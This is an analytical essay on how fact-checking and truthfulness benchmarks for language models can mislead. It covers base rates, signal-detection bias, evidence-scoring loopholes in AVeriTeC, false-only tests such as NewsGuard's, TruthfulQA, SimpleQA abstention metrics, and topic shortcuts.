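The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.9) is 1.28. With these formulas, a negative c means a leaning towards "false". Here is an invented pair of models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
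| c | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Accuracy if 50% of claims are false | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy if 62% are false | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy if 5% are false | 0.71 | 0.89 |

A and B are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, and they are equally accurate on a balanced test. A scores higher on a test with AVeriTeC's share of false claims, but in a population where 5% of claims are false, A is wrong 29% of the time and B only 11%. Someone who used that test to choose a model for that population would choose the wrong one. This mistake would be easy to fix, since moving A's threshold turns it into B, whereas fixing a low d′ usually requires a better model or better evidence.

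*Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) compares two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on a related task, picking out sentences that are worth fact-checking. On one dataset, their F1 scores on those sentences are almost identical, at 0.516 and 0.517. But the smaller model has a recall of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.56, while the larger one has 0.90 and 0.43. By the formulas above, d′ is 0.90 for the smaller model and 1.11 for the larger, and c is −0.30 and −0.73. So the larger model is somewhat better at the task and much more biased towards answering "worth checking", but the F1 scores show neither difference. It flagged 66% of the sentences, though only 27% were worth checking.

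Psychologists use the same split for human readers. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment in which hurrying people lowered their accuracy on news headlines from 72.7% to 69.6%. The whole effect was on discrimination, and people in a hurry didn't become more trusting or more suspicious. (Anyone comparing such studies has to check the sign of c. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* a negative value means leaning towards "false", as it does here, while in *Misinformation effects in an online sample* it means leaning towards "true".)

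The theory can't be applied directly to the always-false strategy because z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a claim to each count and one claim to each total. On AVeriTeC's test split, with "refuted" set against everything else, this gives the strategy a c of about −3.1 and a d′ of about 0.15. The d′ is above zero only because the two groups differ in size, so it doesn't reflect skill.

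The formulas also assume that both groups of scores are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small language models answering trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its answer as the score. The spread was unequal in all 42 conditions. When the spreads are unequal, moving the threshold alone changes the calculated d′, so a small difference in d′ between two models with very different leanings is weak evidence that one is better at telling true claims from false ones. The two Gemma models may be such a case, since both have a balanced accuracy of 0.67.

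An experiment that deliberately shifted the threshold helps show how badly the assumption fails in practice. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes language models that had to spot AI-written texts after the researchers told them what share of the texts was AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold, c, by 1.19 on average, and every shift was towards answering "AI". Sensitivity, d′, changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction, so the two measures separate reasonably well. Swapping the order of the answer options also moved c, by 0.78 on average. If verdicts on claims behave in the same way, a model's tendency to answer "true" or "false" on a truthfulness benchmark depends partly on the prompt.

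Models do sometimes give a nearly constant answer in practice. In 24 of the 72 comparisons, c didn't change because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, whatever share it had been told.

### Which way current models lean

Few evaluations publish enough to calculate a leaning, and those that do point in different directions.

The clearest case of a leaning towards "false" comes from *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), which validates a GPT-based classifier on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. About 91% of them were rated False or Mostly False. The classifier correctly labelled 92.3% of these but only 52.2% of the true and mostly true claims, which gives a c of about −0.7. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, lower than the 90.7% that always answering "false" would have achieved. A full-sized version of the model,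 with a different threshold, had almost the same accuracy (88.5%) but correctly identified 65.7% of the true claims. Accuracy hides this difference, which matters to people whose true claims might be labelled false. The leaning is partly due to the researchers' choice of thresholds.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, found something closer to the opposite. Lai gave four models whole news articles, without any outside evidence, and asked whether each was real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of 1,421 real entertainment articles fake, but caught only 51.3% of 347 fake ones. Together, these rates give a c of about +0.45, so the model leaned towards "real" despite the real articles it called fake. It mainly had trouble telling real entertainment news from fake.

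GPT-5.2 rejected even more of the real entertainment articles, 20.9%, and 12.1% of real hard news. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely rejected either. Without their recall on fake articles, we can't tell whether these two models distinguish real from fake or just tend to answer "real", since a model that always answered "real" would have no false alarms. DeepSeek's answers were also unstable. When Lai repeated the same prompt on the 249 real entertainment articles that DeepSeek had called fake, it changed its answer on 94 of them.

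The same family of models can lean in different directions on different data. Usmanova and colleagues found that models gave the answer "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC, where it is the most common label. On ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims, fewer than 20% are refuted, yet Llama 3.1 70B called more than 85% of them refuted. It had an accuracy of 24% without evidence and 44% with retrieved evidence. Llama 3.1 8B behaved quite differently on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims when Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked it for verdicts without evidence. It called 27% of the claims refuted, against a true share of 61%, and answered "not enough evidence" for 47%. (Saju and colleagues also cite an early test in which ChatGPT was more accurate on true claims than on false ones.)

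So there is no good evidence that current models share a leaning towards "false". The PolitiFact classifier and the Llama result on ClimateFEVER suggest that individual models can lean heavily towards one answer, and those that lean towards "false" score higher on a benchmark where most claims are false. But a model's leaning with one prompt on one set of claims is a poor predictor of its leaning on another set.

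### Credit only with evidence

AVeriTeC has another defence against the constant answer. A system has to submit evidence for each verdict, as up to ten pairs of questions and answers, and gets credit for the verdict only if the evidence is adequate. Since the same fact can come from many web pages, the scoring can't insist on a particular source. It works like this:

1. METEOR, a measure of how similar two texts are in wording, compares each submitted pair with each pair the annotators wrote.
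2. An algorithm matches submitted pairs to the annotators' pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. The total is divided by the number of annotators' pairs. If the result is below 0.25, the verdict counts as wrong.

The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims that receive both a correct verdict and adequate evidence. A system that always answers "refuted" and submits no evidence scores 0. A pipeline that asked questions but left every answer blank scored 0.02. ChatGPT had decent F1 scores but an AVeriTeC score of only 0.10, because it had no search engine and its answers often didn't match the annotators'.

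Requiring adequate evidence stops a system that does no research, but not one that does the research and then ignores it. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) describes a competition entry that combined GPT-4o with Google searches. On the development split it had an accuracy of 0.754 and an AVeriTeC score of 0.486, so about 64% of its correct verdicts came with adequate evidence. If the evidence was adequate equally often for every kind of claim, a system that submitted the same evidence but always answered "refuted" would be correct on the 0.61 of claims labelled refuted and score 0.61 × 0.64 = 0.39. That is most of the 0.486, achieved without judging any of the claims.

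A system can also gain points under the evidence requirement by submitting more pairs. If it submits fewer than the annotators wrote, each missing pair counts as zero. Malon therefore had GPT-4o rephrase its questions and search again until there were five pairs for each claim. On 200 development claims, this barely changed the accuracy, from 0.745 to 0.750, but raised the AVeriTeC score from 0.225 to 0.495. Going from five pairs to ten raised the score on the test split from 0.445 to 0.477.

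Careful humans can fail the requirement too. When two sets of annotators researched the same 100 claims, the second set's questions and answers scored an average of 0.22 against the first set's, below the cut-off of 0.25. The two sets often reached the same verdict from different sources, or asked the same question in different words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend human evaluation as more reliable.

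If a good score required weighing the evidence, slanting the evidence should change the verdicts. Bakke and Heggelund tested this on HerO, a fact-checking pipeline that came second in the 2024 competition. HerO has a language model write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim, then searches for real documents that resemble them. They ran a smaller version, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the instructions so that the imaginary articles would support the claim in one run, refute it in another, and be balanced in a third.

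The slant got through to the search. The supporting and refuting runs had an overlap of only 0.42, meaning that 42% of all the documents found by either run were found by both. But it hardly got any further:

| Instructions | Change in "supported" | Change in "refuted" | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HerO | (28.4% of verdicts) | (66.8% of verdicts) | 0.518 |
| Support the claim | +4.0 points | −4.0 points | 0.480 |
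| Refute the claim | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.490 |
| Be balanced | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.522 |

Bakke and Heggelund take this as a sign that the verdict stage is robust. It may pick out a few key documents that turn up in every run, or the different documents may all have said much the same thing. The verdict stage may instead rely more on the claim and its own default tendencies than on the evidence. Always answering "false" would also appear perfectly robust in this experiment, with zero change in every row. The totals can't separate these explanations, and they could also hide individual verdicts that changed in opposite directions. Running the verdict stage on evidence from unrelated claims would be more informative.

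The slant was also weaker in favour of claims than against them. Llama refused at least once to write in support of 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused to write against only two. A search that starts from such articles will find somewhat less support for controversial claims, whatever the instructions. A developer might never notice this on a benchmark where most claims are false.

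### What balanced metrics leave unsolved

Balanced accuracy exposes the always-false strategy, but it can't show how a detector will perform in use. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 labels 90% of false claims and 20% of true claims "false", a ratio of 4.5. As in the selection model, multiplying the odds that a claim in the population is false by this ratio gives the odds that a claim labeled "false" really is false. If 62% of claims are false, those odds are 1.63 × 4.5 = 7.3, for a precision of 0.88. If 5% are false, they are 0.053 × 4.5 = 0.24, and the precision is 0.19, so about four out of five warnings would be about true claims.

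| Metric | 62% of claims false | 5% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| F1 on "false" | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Balanced accuracy is the only one of these metrics that doesn't change with the base rate. That makes it useful for comparing models across datasets, but it also means that it doesn't reflect the drop in precision. Macro F1 is often treated as a balanced metric, but it depends on precision and so changes with the base rate. A model whose macro F1 falls from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.60 on another may be no worse at judging claims.

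(All of this assumes that recall and specificity stay the same from one population to the next, which is optimistic for the reasons given earlier.)

Rare labels also make scores that average across labels less precise. AVeriTeC's test split has 62 claims labelled as lacking enough evidence and ten times as many refuted claims, but the two labels have equal weight in the average. In balanced accuracy, one of the 62 therefore counts as much as ten refuted claims. If a model gets half of the 62 right, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the refuted claims. The margin is wider in smaller samples. Usmanova and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims when it had the annotators' evidence. If that sample resembles the whole dataset, it contains about four claims with each of the rare labels, so a couple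 of lucky answers could move the score noticeably.

Developers have noticed that a system can score higher if it never predicts the rare labels. Malon's system got an accuracy of 0.415 on 200 development claims when it could choose among all four labels, well below what always answering "false" gets on that split. After Malon removed the two rare labels, accuracy rose to 0.750. Macro F1 also rose, from 0.32 to 0.39, because the gains on the two common labels outweighed the loss of F1 scores of 0.15 and 0.07 on the rare ones. For the same reason, a high macro F1 doesn't show that a system can recognise cherry-picking. In the tests by Usmanova and colleagues, no system got an F1 above 0.22 on that label in AVeriTeC.

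No way of averaging scores helps if the labels are doubtful. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) had eight experts look at claims from 29 datasets. Each expert found at least half of the claims impossible to assess without a web search. Some claims were too vague to assess even with a search, such as one about what "the senator" said, with no name given. Thibault and colleagues argue that accuracy and F1 against fixed labels are no longer enough to evaluate generative models. Under both metrics, a model gets credit for guessing the label of an uncheckable claim but not for pointing out that the claim can't be checked.

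Plain accuracy is still useful when a test has the same mix of claims as the population where people will use the model. It is then the share of answers that will be right, which is what many users want to know. Balanced accuracy can mislead in this case. In a population of 1,000 claims with 50 false ones, the detector above misses 5 false claims and wrongly flags 190 true ones, for 195 mistakes. Always answering "true" makes only 50 mistakes, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.5, compared with 0.85 for the detector.

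A fact-checking tool that never flags anything is useless, so missing a false claim and flagging a true one can't count equally. Compared with never flagging anything, the detector avoids 45 misses but raises 190 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Whether it is depends on how the tool is used. Many false alarms are acceptable in a tool that suggests claims for a journalist to look into, but not in one that deletes posts.

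The detector could also do much better with a different threshold. In signal detection theory, its sensitivity, d′, is 2.12 and its threshold, c, is −0.22. If all mistakes count the same and 5% of claims are false, the best c is about +1.4. The detector would then catch only 37% of the false claims, but it would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the true ones and make about 38 mistakes per 1,000 claims instead of 195. If 62% of claims are false, as in AVeriTeC's test split, the best c is −0.23, almost the same as the detector's current threshold. A developer who tuned it for accuracy on a benchmark with AVeriTeC's mix would therefore have no reason to change the threshold.

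## Tests made only of falsehoods or of questions that models fail

AVeriTeC includes enough supported claims to expose a system that always answers "refuted". Several well-known tests contain only claims that their authors chose for being false, so a system can get a perfect score by denying everything. Other test authors chose questions because a particular AI model had answered them wrongly, which understates how much that model knows and makes comparisons with other models unfair.

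### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on falsehoods from its own database. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sets out the procedure:

1. Analysts take 10 provably false claims that are spreading online, about politics, health, international affairs or companies.
2. They write three prompts for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asks about it neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumes that it is true and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation.
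3. They put all 30 prompts to each chatbot and sort the answers. A debunk refutes the claim, a non-response neither refutes nor repeats it, and misinformation repeats it, with at most a caveat urging caution.

In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time. A NewsGuard press release (2026) gives the rate as 28.79%, which corresponds to 95 of the 330 answers.

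A chatbot's recall is the share of false claims it debunks. Its specificity can't be calculated because the test includes no true claims. This matters because real news is often strange. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports an April 2026 audit that used the false claim that Iran had shot down an American F-15 near its border with Kuwait. In fact, Kuwait's defences had shot down three American F-15s by mistake. A chatbot that dismissed every report of a downed American jet would do well on NewsGuard's prompts but mislead anyone who asked about the real incident.

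Every prompt behind the 28.79% was about a falsehood, and a third of the prompts were attempts to obtain misinformation. The press release describes the figure as how often chatbots repeat false claims "when prompted on controversial news topics", which is easy to misread as meaning that more than a quarter of their answers about such news are false.

NewsGuard has a reasonable answer to some of this. Its aim, as quoted in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), is to track whether models are "getting better at spotting and debunking falsehoods or continuing to repeat them." True claims aren't needed for that. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts on the grounds that some people want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe, and that propagandists use chatbots to produce false stories in bulk. (NewsGuard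 also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it offers its database and custom tests to AI companies.)

Even so, the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Blachez's audit of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, gives separate figures for English:

| Prompt | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| Innocent | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | 6 of 10 |
| Malign | 8 of 10 |
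| All | 15 of 30 |

If nine out of ten people who asked about these claims asked neutrally and the rest asked leading questions, the same answers would give a failure rate of 15% instead of 50%. Malign prompts, unlike the other two kinds, test a chatbot's safeguards rather than its ability to tell true from false, because a chatbot that writes a fake news story on request might still correctly label the story false if asked. With only ten answers to innocent prompts, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from close to zero to about 40%.

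### A rate that doubled while debunking improved

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table adds July 2025, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunk rates for the two Augusts are 100% minus the sum of the other two rates.

| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the falsehood | 18% | 20% | 35% |
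| Gave a non-response | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the falsehood | 51% | 75% | 65% |

The share of falsehoods that chatbots repeated nearly doubled, from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But they also debunked more of the falsehoods in 2025, because they had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts a non-response as a failure, therefore fell from 49% to 35%. When the chatbots did take a position in August 2024, they repeated the falsehood 26% of the time (18 out of 69), compared with 35% a year later, so the lower fail rate doesn't show that they had become better judges.

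The choice of month matters just as much. If the comparison had ended in July 2025, the rise would have been from 18% to 20%. The fail rate was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August, and the chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that quickly. Each edition uses a new sample of ten claims, and if two or three of them are unusually convincing, most of the chatbots may fail on the same ones. Hundreds of answers about ten claims are therefore much weaker evidence than if each answer were about a different claim.

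### Other tests without true claims

Journalists have built similar tests. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the falsehood, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That is a fair objection to reading the result as an error rate for everyday questions, but a poor one to NPR's main comparison, which put the same questions to search engines and found that the chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often. (Full Fact (2026) also tested chatbots on fake content and false claims, and several of them gave misinformation.)

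Academic benchmarks can have the same gap. In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about health, finance and law that each contain a confidently stated falsehood. An answer counts as correct if a reader would learn from it that the premise was false. They call the share of correct answers "accuracy", and the best model reached 94.7% once they excluded meaningless responses. This measure is again recall, and a model that objected to every premise would score very well.

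Szelestey and colleagues could easily have included true statements in their test, because they made their falsehoods by altering true statements and the dataset stores both versions. For the health questions, they started from 202 claims that another dataset had labelled as supported by medical evidence. Asking the same questions with the true statements left in would show how often a model "corrects" something that was right.

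Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) comes closer to testing both true and false premises. It describes a test of commercial chatbots on multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports. Four leading models answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. After the researchers added one subtle error to each question, accuracy ranged from 19% to 70%. The high scores on ordinary questions suggest that these models weren't rejecting most true premises, which a test made only of false premises could not have shown.

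The study also found that a model can be better than another at spotting false premises but worse at answering correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the altered questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, often because its search turned up the right facts anyway. Whether Gemini or Grok ranks first therefore depends on whether a test counts only debunks or only final answers.

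### TruthfulQA and "No comment"

*TruthfulQA* selects for questions that both people and models get wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. For example, they ask whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you smash a mirror. Language models learn by predicting human text, so if people often write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, that becomes a likely answer. Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods, and they expected larger models to produce more of them because larger models predict human text better.

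TruthfulQA has two batches of questions, both written with the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, as the target. For the first batch, the researchers put each question to GPT-3 several times and dropped it if the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437 questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they didn't test on GPT-3.

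The largest models were generally the least truthful. The filter could explain part of this for GPT-3, since Lin and colleagues had removed questions that its largest version could answer. But they hadn't filtered against the GPT-Neo/J family, and its largest model was also 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual. So the filter probably isn't the main reason larger models were less truthful.

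A model can also score well by declining to answer. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that always says "No comment" or "I don't know" is perfectly truthful. The rule is reasonable because someone who admits ignorance hasn't misled anyone. But Lin and colleagues recognised that it makes truthfulness alone a poor target, so they also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

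| | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness) | 58% | 21% | 37% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the best model's truthful answers were uninformative. Its score for truthfulness was a bit over half the human's, but its score for answers that were both true and informative was about a quarter of the human's. Larger models were less truthful, perhaps partly because they gave more informative answers and so had more chances to say something false. That can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't say less.

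### Picking the right answer without the question

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, reported that a simple decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no rules, could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. This is possible partly because the questions are about misconceptions. If an item has one true option and several false ones that repeat the same popular belief, the true one stands out.

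Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom wrote the original benchmark, responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which offers just two options for each question. They found that models scored very similarly on both versions and concluded that earlier results were probably valid. They still recommended switching because future models might exploit the weakness.

Similar scores show that the models weren't relying much on cues that the new version removed. Both versions could still share other cues, and some clearly remain. *Judging by the cover* describes a basic statistical classifier that sees only six surface features of an answer, such as its length, how much it hedges, and whether it opens with a negation. Without seeing the question, it picks the true answer in the two-option format 68.9% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Negation is an unsurprising cue, because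 when test writers choose questions because the popular answer is wrong, the right answer will often begin with "No".

### Filtering against a model

When benchmark authors keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, they make the test harder but also handicap that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. The authors keep the 400 questions that A got wrong. If A gives the same answers again, it scores 0%. B answers 150 of the 400 correctly and scores 38%, although the two models did equally well on the original 1,000.

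Removing the questions that A answers correctly also lowers the scores of models similar to A. A third model, from the same company and trained on much of the same text, could also answer 600 of the 1,000 questions correctly, 550 of them the same ones as A. It would then get only 50 of the remaining 400 right and score 13%. A reader of the leaderboard would conclude that B's developer was far ahead.

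SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, used a milder filter. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the people who wrote the questions looked at four answers from OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of being right, a question has a 94% chance of passing the filter. At 90%, that chance falls to 34%, and a question the models always get right never passes. The filter therefore mostly removes questions that the GPT-4 models reliably get right, including ones that other companies' models might have got wrong.

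Selecting questions that models fail makes sense because older question sets had become too easy, and questions that every model answers correctly don't help compare models. Wei and colleagues also checked whether their test was hard only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions were hard for Claude too, but that doesn't show the comparison was fair. GPT-4o came out ahead despite the filter, so its lead might have been larger on the unfiltered questions. Finding out would require testing both models on the questions that the writers had to abandon.

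Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked wrong. If ten of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, a model that correctly answers 890 of the other 990 will be marked wrong on 100 sound questions and, most likely, all ten faulty ones. Of the 110 questions the filter then keeps, 9% have wrong keys, up from 1% before filtering.

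OpenAI caught many faulty questions by having a second person answer each one and dropping those where the two people disagreed. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels, near-duplicates and an uneven spread of topics, and cut the set to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. Their version has more accurate answers, but because they drew it from OpenAI's questions, it still leaves out what the GPT-4 models reliably knew in 2024.

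### The strategy of never answering

SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On hard questions, two models with about the same knowledge can behave very differently if one often declines to answer and the other usually attempts an answer. The first four columns of this table are from Wei and colleagues' tests of 2024 models, and the last two are derived from them.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | F-score | Correct minus wrong | Wrong, as a share of all not correct |
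|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.6 | −81.9 | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 | 98% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 | 84% |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It rightly ranks always abstaining last, but it penalizes wrong guesses too lightly. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini have almost the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. An extra guess raises the F-score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right would improve GPT-4o's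 score.

Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of one point, the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. Always abstaining would then score zero and beat all eight models they tested, because each was wrong more often than right. That ranking is defensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, so choosing the size of the penalty requires a judgment about what the model is for.

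The last column favours models that decline to answer more than any other column does. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes this measure for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, as the "hallucination rate". It is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would get 0%, the best possible score. In November 2026 the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

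These large differences are useful evidence of how models behave when they don't know a fact, but they don't show which model gives the fewest wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half the rest has a hallucination rate of 50%, but it is wrong on 5% of all questions. A model that answers 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest has a hallucination rate of 10%, but it is wrong on 8% of all questions. To compare the two, a reader also needs the share of questions that each model answers correctly, just as TruthfulQA's readers need informativeness.

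The same strategy works on NewsGuard's figures if a reader looks only at how often chatbots repeat falsehoods, because a chatbot that declines every prompt repeats none. The fail rate prevents this by counting non-responses as failures, but a chatbot that denies every claim still gets a perfect score.

### Teaching people to spot false headlines

Media literacy researchers have faced the same problem with people. If a course teaches people to recognise false news and the test afterwards contains only false headlines, someone who has merely become more suspicious will appear to have learned a lot.

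Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, tested tips for spotting false news that Facebook had shown its users. Among Americans, 32% rated false headlines as accurate without the tips, and 24% did with them. False headlines alone could not have shown whether people had become better at spotting false news or just more doubtful of all news. The study also included mainstream headlines, and the tips lowered trust in those too, but by less, so the gap between people's ratings of mainstream and false news grew by 26.5%. The tips therefore helped people distinguish the two, although part of the drop in belief in false headlines came from general doubt.

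Some other training looks worse on this test. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games in which players learn manipulation techniques by pretending to spread misinformation. Earlier studies had found that players rated fake news as less reliable afterwards. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies using signal detection theory. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games hadn't made players better at telling them apart, but had made them more likely to call any item false, including the true ones.

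## Topics and wording that give the answer away

The subject or style of a claim can also give away its label, and researchers call such a cue a shortcut. For example, fact-checked viral posts are false more often than politicians' statements, so a model that can tell a rumour from a budget figure can make a good guess at the verdict without checking the claim.

### A rule that looks only at genre

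Here is a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 claims, next to 1,000 claims from the population it should represent, such as all the claims people ask a chatbot to check.

| | Benchmark: false | Benchmark: true | Population: false | Population: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral rumours | 540 | 60 | 150 | 450 |
| Politicians' statistics | 120 | 280 | 40 | 360 |
| All | 660 | 340 | 190 | 810 |

Suppose a model calls every rumour false and every statistic true. On the benchmark, it labels 540 + 280 = 820 claims correctly, or 82%, compared with 66% for always answering "false". Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal that the model is using this rule, because the rule's recall and specificity are both 82%. In the population, the model labels only 150 + 360 = 510 claims correctly, or 51%, compared with 81% for always answering "true".

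Both columns contain 600 rumours, but 90% of the rumours in the benchmark are false, compared with 25% of those in the population, because fact-checkers mostly picked false ones. If only the proportion of rumours to statistics had changed, the rule's accuracy would have stayed between 70% and 90%.

The rule's specificity drops from 82% to 44%. The earlier calculations about changing base rates held recall and specificity fixed, and that method would put the rule's precision in the population at about 52%, when it is actually 25%. Scoring each genre separately would have revealed the problem, because the rule gives every claim in a genre the same answer and so has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 in both.

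### Guessing from the claim alone

A claim-only model classifies a claim from its wording alone, without evidence. Gupta and Srikumar trained one on X-Fact in 2021, using a multilingual version of BERT, a small language model standard at the time. They also trained models with five snippets from a Google search for each claim. As a control, they replaced these with random snippets in the same language. The table shows macro F1, in per cent, on X-Fact's three test sets.

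| Model | Same fact-checkers as in training | New fact-checkers, same languages | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 6.9 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Claim only | 38.2 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Claim and random snippets | 37.5 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Claim and real snippets | 38.9 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

On the main test set, a model given only the claim scored 31 points higher than one that always gave the same answer. Replacing random snippets with relevant ones added 1.4 points. This gain was small partly because the snippets often lacked necessary information. For 100 Hindi claims, Gupta and Srikumar found that the snippets were enough for a verdict only 45% of the time, while the full web pages would have been enough for 83% of the claims. So the experiment doesn't show that good evidence would add as little.

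The claim-only model's score collapses on claims from new fact-checkers, which suggests that it had learnt the habits of particular newsrooms. X-Fact makes this easy. In every training language except Portuguese, all the claims come from a single fact-checker, so the language identifies the newsroom. If a Polish site rates most claims "false" and an Italian one prefers "partly true", a model can get a long way by recognising Polish. (New fact-checkers may also use the rating scale differently, which would lower the scores of a model that had learnt something real.)

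This evidence about models is out of date, but the cues are still in the dataset, and a newer model trained on it can learn them.

Wording may give away less in AVeriTeC, where the pipeline without evidence scored lower than always giving the same answer would. This is only weak evidence, because a poor model can miss cues that are there.

### Celebrity names and familiar websites

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) traced some cues to the fact-checkers' choice of stories. They used FakeNewsNet, a collection of articles with verdicts from PolitiFact and from GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity news. A simple model that only counted the words in headlines was about 78% accurate, compared with 81% for a BERT model that read both the headline and the article.

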